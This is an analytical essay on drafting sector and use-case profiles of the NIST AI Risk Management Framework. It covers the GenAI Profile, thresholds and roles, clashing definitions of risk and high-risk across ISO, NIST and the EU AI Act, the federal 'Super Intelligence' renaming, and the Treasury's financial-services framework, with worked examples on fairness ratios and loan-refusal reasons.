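A writer can comment on all 72 subcategories of the AI RMF, select some, or add new outcomes. Commenting on all of them shows readers that none was forgotten, but it produces many rows with nothing new. In its cybersecurity profile for AI, NIST filled such rows with the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Commenters found the phrase ambiguous because a regulated company could read it as a new requirement on top of its existing ones. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), NIST prefers to write that it identified no AI-specific considerations for the cybersecurity program. This wording makes clear that NIST looked for such considerations and found none, so a reader who knows of one can point it out.

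Selecting subcategories makes a shorter document, and the GenAI Profile shows how the selection can come about. An executive order of October 2023 told NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. The agency set up a public working group, which concentrated on governance, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from), testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. NIST built the profile around 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

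- easier access to information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false content that a system states with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts, for example from the computing that models need
- harmful bias, and outputs that become too uniform
- human-AI configuration, such as people trusting a system too much or becoming emotionally entangled with it
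- damage to information integrity, including large disinformation campaigns
- weaker information security, including easier hacking
- violations of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- problems in the value chain, such as components from suppliers whom nobody vetted

The draft also had 12 risks. It was open for comment from April 29 to June 2, 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* counts more than 400 possible actions in the draft. The final text of July 2024 has more than 200, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *NIST's New Generative AI Profile* (2024). So NIST removed or merged roughly half of the actions in under two months after comments closed.

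Some commenters had asked for a more manageable list. Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, pointed out that NIST had marked most subcategories as "foundational", which still left several hundred foundational actions. They wanted NIST to mark individual actions as core or non-core, and to sort them by how mature an organization and its technology needed to be. For example, an organization could set up a complaints hotline right away, but some methods of marking AI-generated content needed more development.

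They also proposed six risks that don't have their own headings in the final list: election interference, job losses from automation, accidents, manipulation or deception of users, failures that spread across many uses of AI at once, and humans losing control of AI systems.

Readers can't tell from the counts what kinds of action NIST cut, and the final text doesn't list deletions. Comparing action numbers isn't enough either, because NIST moved some actions to different subcategories and renumbered them. For example, an action on "go/no-go" decisions, meaning whether to deploy a system, was GV-4.3-003 in the draft and is GV-1.3-002 in the final text. Someone who compared only the numbers would wrongly conclude that NIST had deleted it. NIST also renamed the draft risk category "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" to "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", but a footnote in the final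 text still has the old name.

A writer can avoid this confusion with a one-page change log that lists each deleted or merged item with a reason. Without one, readers of the next version can't tell whether NIST judged a missing action useless or merged it into another.

### What comes first

Most organizations can't do everything at once, so a profile writer has to decide whether to rank the subcategories. NIST's preliminary cybersecurity profile for AI had three levels: high, moderate and foundational. After more than 1,400 comments, many of them on other subjects, the agency considered four options:

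- keep the three levels and define them better
- add a fourth level for tasks that have to come before everything else
- replace the levels with a scale of how far AI changes each subcategory
- drop priorities altogether

NIST prefers to drop priority rankings. Priorities differ between a hospital and a shop, AI changes quickly enough to make any ranking outdated, and an organization that combines two profiles may find that they rank the same subcategory differently. NIST also worries that if a profile gives a subcategory the lowest rank, a security manager who considers it critical may have trouble getting money for it.

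MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, makes the counterargument in *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023). It considers a prioritized approach essential because AI and critical infrastructure are each too vast to address otherwise.

NIST's arguments against ranking are strong for a profile that covers a technology in every sector. They are weaker for a single sector, where the agency says priorities can work well. A water association knows which failures make people ill, and a small utility needs that knowledge more than flexibility. The critical-infrastructure profile falls between the two, since it covers one broad setting but many sectors. It could require each sector to do its own ranking. However, NIST seems to be moving away from rankings even in narrower profiles. On December 2, 2026, NIST (2026) released a revised draft for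 semiconductor manufacturing without the criticality tables of the earlier version.

Without priorities, organizations tend to start with the cheapest measures, so a year later they may have an AI policy and a training video but no way to switch the system off. Badly named priority levels also cause confusion. "Foundational" marked the subcategories to start with in the GenAI draft, but the third and least urgent level in the cybersecurity draft.

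### Thresholds

A threshold is the value at which somebody has to act. The profile can fix the value, prescribe a method for setting it, or leave the choice to the organization.

The GenAI Profile mostly leaves organizations to set their own thresholds. In the draft, NIST suggested that they establish "minimum thresholds for performance" as part of approving a deployment. The final wording, which the Secure Controls Framework reproduces, changes this to thresholds for "performance or assurance criteria". The addition may help where performance is hard to measure, but it also allows a company to set a minimum for its documentation without setting one for the system's accuracy. Another action, MG-2.2-001, as listed in myctrl.tools' *Manage 2*, has organizations compare a system's outputs with their own predefined risk tolerance, so an organization with a generous tolerance will pass easily.

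A fixed value is easy to check and gives every organization the same minimum, but it can be wrong for many of them and become outdated. As a compromise, the writer could prescribe a method instead, requiring each operator to set a limit before testing begins, give reasons for it and have someone outside the project sign it.

Writers of infrastructure profiles can often borrow numerical values from existing safety rules. For example, US drinking-water rules cap chlorine at 4 milligrams per liter, whether a person or a model sets the dose. But utilities comply with that limit as a yearly average, so it can't serve as an alarm for a model that went wrong in the past ten minutes. Writers need to give each borrowed value a time period that fits its new purpose.

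If a profile doesn't specify when to set the threshold, people usually set it after seeing the test scores. An assessor can spot this by comparing the date on the threshold with the date on the scores.

### Who is responsible, and how the Playbook helps

Naming "the organization" as responsible is the easiest choice but the least useful, because it doesn't identify any particular employee. Naming a person is clear until that person leaves. A role, such as the shift supervisor, still applies when staff change, but small organizations may not have that role. The writer can allow for this by describing the authority the person needs, such as being able to stop the system without asking anyone.

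A profile also has to divide responsibilities between the buyer and the supplier. If a supplier updates a model overnight, for example, either company could retest it. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop on incidents raised this division of responsibilities as an unresolved issue. If the profile doesn't settle it, that is left to the contract, and if neither does, the companies will argue about it after an incident.

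The AI RMF addresses roles in GOVERN 2.1. NIST asks there that roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk be "documented and are clear to individuals and teams throughout the organization". The AI RMF Playbook offers help with this, as it does for every subcategory. Each entry explains the outcome, suggests actions, lists questions that an organization can answer in its documentation, and points to further reading. For GOVERN 2.1, the suggested actions include policies that:

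- define AI risk roles for positions from the board of directors to procurement staff
- promote regular communication among the people who manage AI risk
- separate the management of development from the management of testing
- identify and prevent conflicts of interest
- counteract confirmation bias and market pressure

These actions differ greatly in the time and staff they require. Regular communication may take one meeting a month. Separating testing from development can require a second manager who is able to delay a launch, but it would probably catch the most mistakes. Since the whole Playbook is optional, a company can hold the meeting, skip the separation without having to record that it did, and truthfully say that it uses the Playbook.

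A profile writer can fix some of this by turning one or two suggestions into requirements, or by asking users to give a reason for every action they decline. Asking for reasons takes little effort, but staff may eventually paste in the same sentence every time. Requiring that testing be kept separate would be better for a large utility but impossible for the water department with two operators.

### What counts as done

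A profile can accept a document, an activity or a result as proof. Documents are easy to produce and check. Activities, such as drills and tests, take staff time but show whether people can do what the document describes. Results come closest to what the public cares about, but serious accidents are rare, so a year without one could be luck.

GOVERN 2.1 needs at least two kinds of proof because it requires roles to be both documented and clear to people. An organization chart can show only that they are documented. To check that they are clear, an assessor could visit the control room during a night shift and ask the operator who is allowed to turn the AI off. When a profile accepts only documents, operators tend to be confused about roles even though the files are complete, and nobody notices until the first emergency.

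### GOVERN 2.1 for a water utility, drafted twice

Both versions below are invented, including the numbers.

The vague version is "The utility should establish clear roles and lines of communication for managing the risks of AI in its operations, as appropriate, and should document them."

The testable version reads: "To protect the people who drink the water, the operations manager must name one operator on every shift who may switch chlorine dosing from AI to manual control without asking anyone. The manager must do this before an AI system first sets a dose. The operator must switch within ten minutes if chlorine in the water leaving the plant falls below 0.5 or rises above 3 milligrams per liter, and must then phone the manager. Twice a year, every shift must pass an unannounced drill. The utility must keep shift rosters and timed drill records for three years."

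| Choice | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | "Operations", which could include billing | AI that sets chlorine doses |
| Reader | Anyone at the utility | The operations manager and shift operators |
| Whose harm | Open | People who drink the water |
| Subcategory | Keeps GOVERN 2.1 in general terms | Narrows GOVERN 2.1 to one hazard and adds a power to take over |
| Priority | None | Before the system first sets a dose |
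| Threshold | "As appropriate" | Below 0.5 or above 3 milligrams per liter, with ten minutes to act |
| Who is responsible | "The utility" | The manager appoints; the operator switches and phones |
| What counts as done | Some document | Rosters, and a passed drill on every shift twice a year |
| How strictly | Should | Must |

GOVERN 2.1 applies to every AI risk in the organization, but the testable clause covers only chlorine. The writer therefore has to state that the clause is narrower and say where the utility assigns its other roles. Otherwise the narrowing is meaning loss, however precise the clause is.

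It may also be wrong in places. A faulty sensor could make operators switch to manual control every week until they stop taking the alarm seriously, in which case the writer should require a second reading before the switch. Many small plants also have nobody on site at night. Their managers would see that they can't meet the ten-minute limit and object, and the writer could then allow remote switching or rule out AI dosing at unattended plants. They wouldn't object to the vague version, because they could sign it without changing anything.

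## How key words change meaning between documents

A writer can copy a clause word for word and still change what people have to do if the new document defines one of its words differently. MAP 1.5 of the AI RMF, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented," could go unchanged into a bank's internal policy or a guide to European law. The bank's managers might then comply with it by setting a limit on financial losses, while the guide's readers might comply by setting one on harm to the public.

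Replacing a key word with each document's definition of it usually shows how the meanings differ. This is possible in standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) because its drafting rules require definitions that can replace the term in a sentence.

### Three definitions of risk

ISO 31000, ISO's general standard for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what people expected, good or bad. For a company that wants to deliver on time, a possible strike is a risk, and so is the chance that a new warehouse speeds up deliveries. The objectives are normally those of the organization that uses the standard.

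NIST defines risk as the combination of probability and consequences. It cites ISO 31000 as a source but leaves out that standard's reference to objectives. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web version of the relevant AI RMF chapter, the consequences can be positive, negative or both. In its concept paper for the framework, NIST noted that some interpretations of risk consider only bad outcomes and announced a broader definition.

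The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Benefits are not part of the definition. A company that develops a system the Act classes as high-risk must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right to protection from discrimination.

### One hiring tool, three results

In an invented example, a staffing company uses an AI tool to screen 20,000 qualified applicants a year, half of them women. The tool rejects 30 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women. If it rejected women at the same rate as men, 1,500 more women would get an interview each year. The tool saves the company $2 million a year, and its lawyers estimate a 5 percent chance each year of a lawsuit costing $4 million, an average of $200,000 a year.

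| Definition | The $2 million saving | The 1,500 women | Likely entry in the risk register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000, with profit as the objective | Counts as a positive effect | Count only through the lawsuit | A worthwhile tool with a $200,000 legal risk |
| AI RMF | Counts as a positive impact | Count as a negative impact on people | A gain and a harm, with no rule for weighing one against the other |
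| EU AI Act | Does not count | Count as harm | A severe and nearly certain harm that the developer has to reduce |

How a company defines risk changes the tolerance it documents under MAP 1.5. A company that measures risk by its profits could set a tolerance of $500,000 a year in legal costs, and the tool would pass easily. A company that starts from the Act's definition would need a limit on the harm to applicants, such as a maximum gap between the two rejection rates. It could still accept some remaining risk, because the Act does not require zero risk, but it could not use the saving to offset the harm to the rejected women.

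The definitions also differ on harm that is already expected. Once the company has measured the gap, it expects the tool to reject those 1,500 women. On a strict reading of ISO 31000, an expected outcome is not a deviation and so not a risk, and only the lawsuit is still uncertain. Under the Act, the risk is larger because the probability of harm is now close to 100 percent. Few risk managers would read ISO 31000 so literally, but a risk register that lists only "possible discrimination claims" also leaves out the harm to the women.

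Under ISO 31000, managers can take the women into account by adopting fair treatment of applicants as an objective. The 1,500 rejections then count directly. But a profile that only requires companies to "manage risk in line with ISO 31000" leaves that choice to the managers.

### Why the ISO standards do not serve the AI Act by themselves

European officials met this problem when they needed technical standards for the EU AI Act. ISO already had a standard on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the existing international work was not enough because the Act concerns the risks that AI systems pose to individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the ISO standards concentrate on organizations and their objectives.

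The Joint Research Centre also wanted standards that set clear requirements for particular AI systems throughout their life. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so a company can follow it carefully and still have no test that a given hiring tool must pass. Europe's standards bodies have therefore been drafting a separate standard on AI risk management. Following the standards written for the Act can have legal effects that following ISO/IEC 23894 does not have.

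The staffing company could reuse much of its ISO work, such as the register, the review meetings and the records of who approved what. But it would have to decide again what counts as a risk and how bad each one is. A crosswalk that pairs "risk assessment" in one document with the same term in the other would not show that this work has to be redone.

### Safety with and without tolerable risk

NIST took its definition of a safe AI system from ISO/IEC TS 5723. Under defined conditions, the system should not put people's lives or health, their property or the environment in danger. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees use when they write safety standards for products, instead defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

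In another invented example, an AI system sets the dose on hospital infusion pumps. In normal use it gives a dangerous overdose about once in a million treatments, a tenth as often as nurses who set the pumps by hand. The hospital and its regulator have agreed to tolerate the system's rate. The system is therefore safe under Guide 51, because the remaining risk is tolerable, but unsafe under a literal reading of NIST's definition, because it sometimes endangers a patient under the conditions its makers defined.

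The AI RMF covers tolerable risk, but MEASURE 2.6 lists it separately from safety. A reader who takes "safe" in the Guide 51 sense would see the same requirement twice, and an editor might cut one as a repetition.

The results can also be reversed. Suppose the makers of the pump system define its conditions as "adult patients only", and a ward uses it for a child. The makers could call it safe by NIST's definition, since the danger arose outside the defined conditions. Guide 51 tells standards writers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a busy ward using the nearest pump is easy to foresee. A profile for hospitals should state which patients and which mistakes its safety clauses cover.

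### Two ways to be high-risk

In law, "high-risk" is often a category with its own criteria, though the term suggests the top of a scale. The EU AI Act's high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and a list of uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and safety components in the water supply. A system on the list can be excluded if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

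Colorado's AI act, as first passed in 2024, instead defined a system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone, for example about a job, a loan or housing.

| System | EU AI Act | Colorado's act as first passed |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | High-risk | High-risk |
| Software that tells a private landlord which tenants to accept, based on references | Not on the list | High-risk |
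| A system that monitors water pressure and closes a valve before a pipe bursts | High-risk | Not high-risk, because it decides nothing about a particular person |

The landlord's software could fall into the EU category if it also judged applicants' creditworthiness, so a small change to the product can change its classification.

The meaning of "high-risk" affects the inventory under GOVERN 1.6, because the Playbook's minimum covers only high-risk systems and high-stakes settings. A property company that used the EU meaning and didn't consider whether the setting was high-stakes would leave the tenant software off its list. Many organizations use neither legal meaning and score systems on their own scale. "High-risk" in their policies depends on how they define risk, so the staffing company's profitable tool might be rated low-risk.

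### Topics that NIST has to remove

The wording of the AI RMF is about to change, though readers normally treat it as the fixed reference for profiles. NIST reports on the framework's web version that the White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 tasked NIST with eliminating "references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it updates the framework.

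Some of the affected text is easy to find. GOVERN 3 prioritizes diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and GOVERN 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about AI risk. Its examples of diversity are demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds. NIST could delete the whole subcategory or only the word "demographics". If it deleted only that word, the subcategory would keep its number and most of its wording, and an all-male team of engineers, lawyers and psychologists could still count as diverse.

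The result for the hiring tool is harder to predict. The instruction does not mention discrimination or bias, and fairness is one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. But the executive summary also warns of "inequitable" outcomes for individuals and communities, and someone searching the text for anything related to equity will find that passage.

The instruction, as NIST reports it, names the AI RMF but not the GenAI Profile. The profile's 12 risks include environmental impacts and damage to information integrity, so a profile could cover subjects that its parent framework no longer mentions. Profile writers should cite the version they used, for example "AI RMF 1.0, GOVERN 3.1", because the text under that number may soon be changed or removed.

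NIST can keep such changes visible through the version control table it committed to in the original framework, which is meant to give the number, date and description of every change. If the table lists each altered subcategory, readers can see what was removed and decide whether to keep it in a profile. An entry such as "revised in line with the AI Action Plan" would be true but too vague to help them decide.

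### "Super intelligence" as a name for ordinary AI

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, renamed AI "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in federal documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new name applies to agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits, while existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the term "AI". DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that an internal State Department cable extends the change to emails, speeches and official titles, again with an exception for legal language.

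The order defines super intelligence (SI) using the existing statutory definition of AI, so the law still covers the same technology. That definition includes any machine-based system that can, for objectives defined by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A spam filter, for example, meets the definition and is therefore now classed as SI in federal documents.

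NIST began switching from "AI" to "SI" at once. Its AI topic page, which dates from 2017, has been titled *Super intelligence* since September 30. On its AI program page, NIST now describes "over 40 years" of expertise in "SI-related research". One heading there still reads "Using AI to Enhance Productivity", but the sentence below it begins "Using SI".

The change also appears in a document meant to standardize terminology. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), a draft dated November 9, updates NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, which its staff use to develop control overlays. The abstract of the 2025 edition described a glossary for the security of "AI systems", and the new abstract has almost the same sentence with "SI systems". The keywords still include "artificial intelligence". The report also moved from the series NIST AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102, which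 makes it harder to trace a definition back to an earlier edition.

The new name, "superintelligence", already had another meaning. It typically means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Six days before the president signed the order, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered a bill that uses the word for one type of AI, which its sponsors want to prohibit.

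Suppose a contract signed next year reads, "The supplier must not deploy SI without the board's approval." Under the order's definition, the supplier needs approval even for a spam filter, while under the older one it may never need approval at all. Spelling helps a little to distinguish the two senses, because the technology industry usually writes the term as one word and the order writes it as two. But news reports on the order use both spellings, and the abbreviation is the same for both.

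State and federal politicians have made consistent usage less likely. Giella reports that California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, predicted that from next year Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". A company could then find "SI" used with different meanings in an agency's guidance and a congressional bill. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey describes the practical task for companies as managing two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not necessarily in all.

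Even a careful replacement of "AI" with "SI" in the AI RMF could shift its scope slightly. The framework's definition of an AI system covers "outputs such as" predictions, recommendations or decisions, and does not require humans to define the objectives. The statute lists only those three kinds of output and does require human-defined objectives. When one AI agent assigns goals to another, the second agent clearly fits the framework's definition, but lawyers could dispute whether it fits the statute's. If NIST adopts "SI" in the revised framework, it will have to specify which definition applies.

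Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, ending on November 28, 2026, to draft a legal definition of SI and address possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. No proposal seems to be public, and Giella's article of December 6 still gives the borrowed definition. Kratsios may have submitted a text privately, but only Congress can change the statute. Until it does, a profile writer can treat "SI" in federal guidance as another word for AI in the statutory sense, and should say so in the profile.

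### What a shared glossary can fix

The US financial sector has tried to define its AI terms before disagreements over them reach auditors. In February 2026, the Treasury released an AI Lexicon together with a version of the AI RMF for the financial sector. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes the lexicon as a set of common definitions for AI concepts, capabilities and risk management terms. Financial regulators and industry representatives developed it in partnership so that legal, technical and business staff could communicate consistently.

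To a data scientist at a bank, "bias" can mean any systematic error, such as a model that overestimates house prices, but to the bank's lawyer it suggests illegal discrimination. If both sign a report that a lending model has "no significant bias", they may have agreed to different statements. With a shared definition, one of them would notice the difference before signing.

A lexicon works only where people adopt it, and it cannot override a law. A bank that falls under the EU AI Act has to use the Act's definition of "risk" when complying with it, even if the bank's own glossary defines the word differently. The glossary may need two entries for "risk", each with a note on where it applies.

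A glossary also cannot settle a dispute about values. The staffing company and its critics could agree on the Act's definition of risk, word for word, and still disagree about how severe it is to lose an interview. Defining "severity" would move the argument to the words in that definition. Someone eventually has to set a limit and defend it, but readers may not notice that nobody has if the glossary makes the question look settled.

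Glossaries also become outdated. The Treasury published its lexicon seven months before federal agencies had to stop writing "AI". The order that required this change does not require the Treasury to rewrite the lexicon, so banks' standard vocabulary now uses a different main term from new federal guidance.

A profile writer can make each important definition clearer by adding a borderline case. The entry for "risk" in the staffing company's profile could read, "Includes qualified applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects, even if none of them complains." A manager who had counted only lawsuits would then see that the register is incomplete.

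## The same principles in finance and in health care

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released on February 19, 2026, is the fullest sector version of the AI RMF so far. It keeps NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and adds 230 control objectives below them, with examples of controls and evidence. Hospitals have a shorter and looser guide that covers some of the same principles. Both include fairness and explanation, but a loan officer and a nurse will do quite different things to follow them.

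### Who wrote the finance framework

The Cyber Risk Institute, the nonprofit that maintains the finance sector's cybersecurity profile, published the document, though commentators often call it Treasury's framework. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, which also announces the AI Lexicon, an official presents it as one of the "practical resources that institutions can use". According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), more than 100 banks, insurers, investment firms and trade associations took part through the industry's coordinating council, and NIST also contributed. KPMG helped write the framework and now sells help with using it. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) also lists federal and state regulators as participants.

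Industry authorship makes the objectives more realistic, because a bank's risk staff know which tests they can run. It also means that a supervisor may later judge firms by a standard they helped to write.

The framework is voluntary. In *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen calls it "soft law" but still expects it to come up in bank examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations.

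### Four parts and a fourth tier

A firm works with four documents:

- **Adoption-stage questionnaire:** the firm compares its use of AI with a set of statements and finds its stage.
- **Risk and control matrix:** each row has a control objective, the risk it addresses, the stages at which it applies, short implementation guidance, the NIST subcategory above it and one characteristic of trustworthy AI.
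- **Guidebook:** this explains how to use the questionnaire and the matrix, and contains a glossary and a list of references.
- **Control objective reference guide:** for every objective, it gives five example controls and four examples of evidence.

The reference guide gives about 1,150 controls and 920 pieces of evidence as illustrations. KPMG warns that they don't guarantee a firm will satisfy a regulator or an auditor, and advises firms to weigh the value of evidence against the cost of producing it.

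The institute describes its control objectives as a fourth tier below NIST's three. KPMG shows one full chain through these tiers. GOVERN 1.1 calls for organizations to understand, manage and document legal requirements involving AI. Objective GV-1.1.1 adds contractual obligations and calls for the organization to build all these requirements into its operations and verify compliance "as requirements evolve". The objective is clearer than NIST's text about what the organization must cover and what should prompt it to act, but it sets no deadline and names only "the organization". KPMG confirms that the framework gives no instructions for particular roles.

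The objectives are also spread unevenly. The table divides KPMG's counts by the number of subcategories in the AI RMF.

| Function | NIST subcategories | Control objectives | Objectives per subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 81 | 4.3 |
| Map | 18 | 47 | 2.6 |
| Measure | 22 | 59 | 2.7 |
| Manage | 13 | 43 | 3.3 |

Govern, which covers policies, roles and training, grew the most. Measure, which covers tests, has the most subcategories but fewer objectives per subcategory. The counts suggest that a firm could satisfy a large share of the 230 objectives with paperwork, though they don't prove that the writers neglected testing, since one testing objective can take far more work than five policies.

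### Two banks and one questionnaire

The questionnaire has six statements for each stage, on business impact, governance, deployment, third-party AI, organizational goals, and data sensitivity. A firm starts with the most advanced stage and works down. It stops at the first stage where any of the six statements fits, as FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. A single risky use can therefore decide the stage of the whole firm.

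| Stage | Typical use of AI | Objectives that apply | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | None in critical functions or business decisions | 21 | 21 |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks, with no sensitive data and no contact with customers | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | Influences some outcomes, but not critical business decisions | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | Acts autonomously in critical functions or with sensitive data | 230 | 37 |

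Staff at a hypothetical community bank with $600 million in assets use an AI assistant to draft internal memos, and never enter customer data. None of the statements for the top two stages fits the bank, so it is at the minimal stage, where 126 objectives apply. Then it buys a chatbot that answers customers' questions. KPMG's summary of the minimal stage excludes customer-facing AI, so the bank should probably move up to the evolving stage, where 193 objectives apply. A year later it buys a tool that approves and refuses car loans automatically. The bank is now at the embedded stage, and all 230 objectives apply.

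An invented national bank with its own fraud and credit models can place itself in the top stage within a few minutes, because the first statement it reads for that stage fits. It has the same 230 objectives as the community bank, but it also has a team whose job is to test models, while the community bank has a compliance officer and a supplier who may not hand over test data.

So the controls a bank needs under the framework depend on how it uses AI, and largely not on its size. This is right for the borrower, since a wrongful refusal does the same harm at either bank. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes the stages as a way for banks to avoid wasting resources on controls that don't apply to them yet. The community bank had that benefit only until it bought the loan tool.

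FTI Consulting points out that a bank needs to know where it uses AI before it can answer the questionnaire, but building that inventory is itself one of the tasks in the matrix, under GV-1.6. Its example is a mid-sized bank that has given every employee ChatGPT. If one of them pastes in a customer's file, the bank may belong at a higher stage than its managers think. FTI Consulting recommends choosing the higher stage when in doubt. But banks have an incentive to choose the lower one, because a bank that rates itself minimal instead of evolving has 67 fewer objectives to meet, and nobody outside has to approve the rating.

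FTI Consulting also calls the stages "maturity levels". In risk management, maturity usually means how good an organization's controls are, but these stages mostly describe how much the organization relies on AI. A bank that relied on AI to make reckless loans, with no oversight, would count as "embedded", the highest level. A director told that the bank had reached "the highest maturity level" could easily think its controls were good.

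### Fairness in a bank

Under MEASURE 2.11 of the AI RMF, organizations evaluate the fairness and bias issues they identified under Map and document the results. NIST does not specify the groups, the measure or the timing.

The finance objectives are more definite. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes them as covering structured bias testing, monitoring for drift (changes in a model's behavior over time) and adverse impact analysis, and connects them with the laws on fair lending and credit reporting. An adverse impact analysis compares outcomes between groups. One common measure is a ratio:

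adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the group in question ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

If a bank approves 45 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants, the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.75. Many analysts treat a ratio under 0.8 as a warning. That threshold comes from US guidelines on hiring.

In the table, the last column is an invented control and piece of evidence of the kind a bank might derive from these objectives.

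| Question | MEASURE 2.11 | Finance objectives, as Lowenstein Sandler describe them | Invented control and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Nobody named | The institution | The validation team tests; the fair-lending officer decides |
| On what? | Fairness and bias identified under Map | Bias, drift and adverse impact | Automated decisions on credit cards |
| What trigger? | None | Testing, then continued monitoring | Before launch and every quarter |
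| How strictly? | Voluntary | Voluntary | The officer must suspend the model or justify keeping it if the ratio is below 0.8 |
| What evidence? | Documented results | Examples in the reference guide | The dated calculation and the officer's signed decision |

All five answers are more specific by the last column, and the control also requires somebody to act on a bad result, a duty that the AI RMF places under Manage. An independent project made the same addition in *Control 2.11*, a bias-testing control for AI agents at financial firms. *Control 2.11* cites MEASURE 2.11, but its objective is to "identify and remediate discriminatory outputs", so a firm that only documents those outputs has not met it.

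The ratio is less reliable than it looks because the bank has to estimate each applicant's race, typically from surname and address. US lenders generally may not ask credit-card applicants about their race. An assessor should ask for the estimation method along with the result.

Some of NIST's meaning is also lost when "fairness" comes to mean approval rates. The AI RMF warns that a system can treat demographic groups roughly evenly and still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. A blind customer whose screen reader can't handle the application form never applies, so the ratio of approval rates doesn't count them. It also doesn't count a customer whose account a fraud model has frozen by mistake, since no one refused them a loan. A bank can close these gaps by testing the form with disabled users and comparing wrongful freezes between groups, but only if someone notices that the meaning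 has narrowed.

Filtering the matrix can also hide relevant objectives, because it labels each one with only its primary characteristic of trustworthy AI, although KPMG acknowledges that several may apply. An objective on data quality might be labelled "valid and reliable", so a manager who filters for "fair" would miss it, even if poor data about one group had caused bias.

### Explanation in a bank

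MEASURE 2.9 of the AI RMF covers explainability and interpretability. The organization explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets its output in context, so that people can use and govern the model responsibly. The subcategory does not specify who should receive the explanation.

According to Lowenstein Sandler's guide, the finance objectives require institutions to define explainability thresholds in proportion to risk, and to set up ways to document and communicate explanations. This improves two of the five answers, because the object is now a threshold and strictness depends on risk, but each institution still picks its own threshold.

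The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation entitle a refused loan applicant to the specific main reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot just write that the applicant's score was too low. This duty is much older than machine learning, and it is why "explanation" in consumer lending often means a short list of reasons in a letter.

Producing that list from a model takes several steps. The lender compares the applicant with a reference applicant, works out how much each factor contributed to the difference in score, ranks the factors, and translates the largest into plain language. The choice of reference can change the reasons. Suppose an invented model works like this:

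score = 600 − 2 × (percent of card limit used) − 40 × (missed payments in the past year) + 5 × (years of credit history)

A lender approves applicants who score at least 490. One applicant uses 80 percent of her card limit, has missed one payment and has two years of credit history, which gives her a score of 410. The lender could compare her with the average approved applicant, who uses 30 percent of the limit, has missed no payments, has 15 years of history and scores 615. It could also compare her with an applicant who barely passed, who uses 65 percent of the limit, has missed no payments, has five years of history and scores 495.

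| Factor | Points lost against the average approved applicant | Points lost against one who barely passed |
|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 100 | 30 |
| Missed payment | 40 | 40 |
| Short credit history | 65 | 15 |
| Total | 205 | 85 |

If the letter has room for two reasons, the first comparison gives high card balances and a short history, and the second gives the missed payment and high card balances. Both letters would be accurate, but only the second mentions the missed payment, which might be an error she could have corrected. In a more complex model the factors interact, and the lender also has to choose a method for calculating how much each one contributed to the result. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) has a chapter on these notices, with separate parts on generating the reasons and on wording them so that people can use them.

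A hypothetical control for this would have the compliance team choose the reference group before launch, give reasons for the choice, and check 50 refusal letters each quarter against the model's calculations. The evidence would be the letters, the calculations and a record of any corrections. This control specifies who acts, when and with what proof. But it covers only refusals, and a letter to one applicant does little to help the bank's directors understand the model, which was part of NIST's purpose.

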